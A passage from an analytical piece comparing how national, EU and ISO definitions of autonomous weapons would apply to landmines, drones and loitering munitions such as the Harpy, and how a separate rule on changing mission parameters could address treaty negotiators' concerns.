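| EU AI Act | Not an AI system | AI system, because the recogniser learned from data | AI system only if some other part of it infers |

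The texts largely agree about landmines and remotely flown drones but differ about loitering munitions, the weapons that worry governments most.

The British and Chinese definitions come closer to what frightens people about autonomous weapons, which is a machine that acts on its own understanding of the war or learns to do things nobody intended. But a treaty that used either definition in 2018 would have had no existing weapons to prohibit. ISO/IEC's definition of autonomy, which requires that a system can change its own goal, would have had much the same result.

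The behavioural definitions apply to weapons that armies already have, including some old and fairly simple ones. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area, compares the radar signals it receives with a library of hostile ones, and attacks any source that matches. It doesn't need a neural network, and Anews notes that not all autonomous weapons rely on artificial intelligence.

The breadth of these definitions does less harm than it might seem, because a separate part of the text determines what is forbidden. During the dispute over "identify", France wanted to keep the definition wide, and several delegations pointed out that covering a weapon doesn't in itself prohibit it. Stop Killer Robots likewise argued that states should work out prohibitions and duties for a wide range of systems. Governments that own such weapons may still fear that a definition is the first step towards a ban. Türkiye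 insisted that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

Broad definitions can also cover simple machines, so each text needs a way to exclude them. Sari gives a principled reason for excluding the landmine. Selecting means choosing between alternatives by some criterion, and a mine just reacts to whatever touches it. The Harpy does select, because it searches for candidates and checks each against its library.

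This argument isn't quite convincing. A mine also applies a criterion, though a very crude one, if it waits while lighter objects pass over it and explodes only under the weight of a lorry or more. The two weapons do differ, but only in degree. A better reason for leaving mines out, though one unrelated to autonomy, is that the same convention already has a protocol on them.

A separate rule can address the worries behind the stricter definitions without making them part of the definition. The December 2025 draft called on states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Türkiye's statement before the adoption indicates that the final report still contains a provision about mission parameters. Such a rule addresses weapons that revise their goals, but it applies to weapons that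 already count as autonomous for simpler reasons. If inspectors and a government disagree about whether a munition changed its mission, the other rules still apply to it. Under China's 2018 list, a disagreement about whether the munition had learned anything unexpected would leave it unclear whether any of the rules applied.
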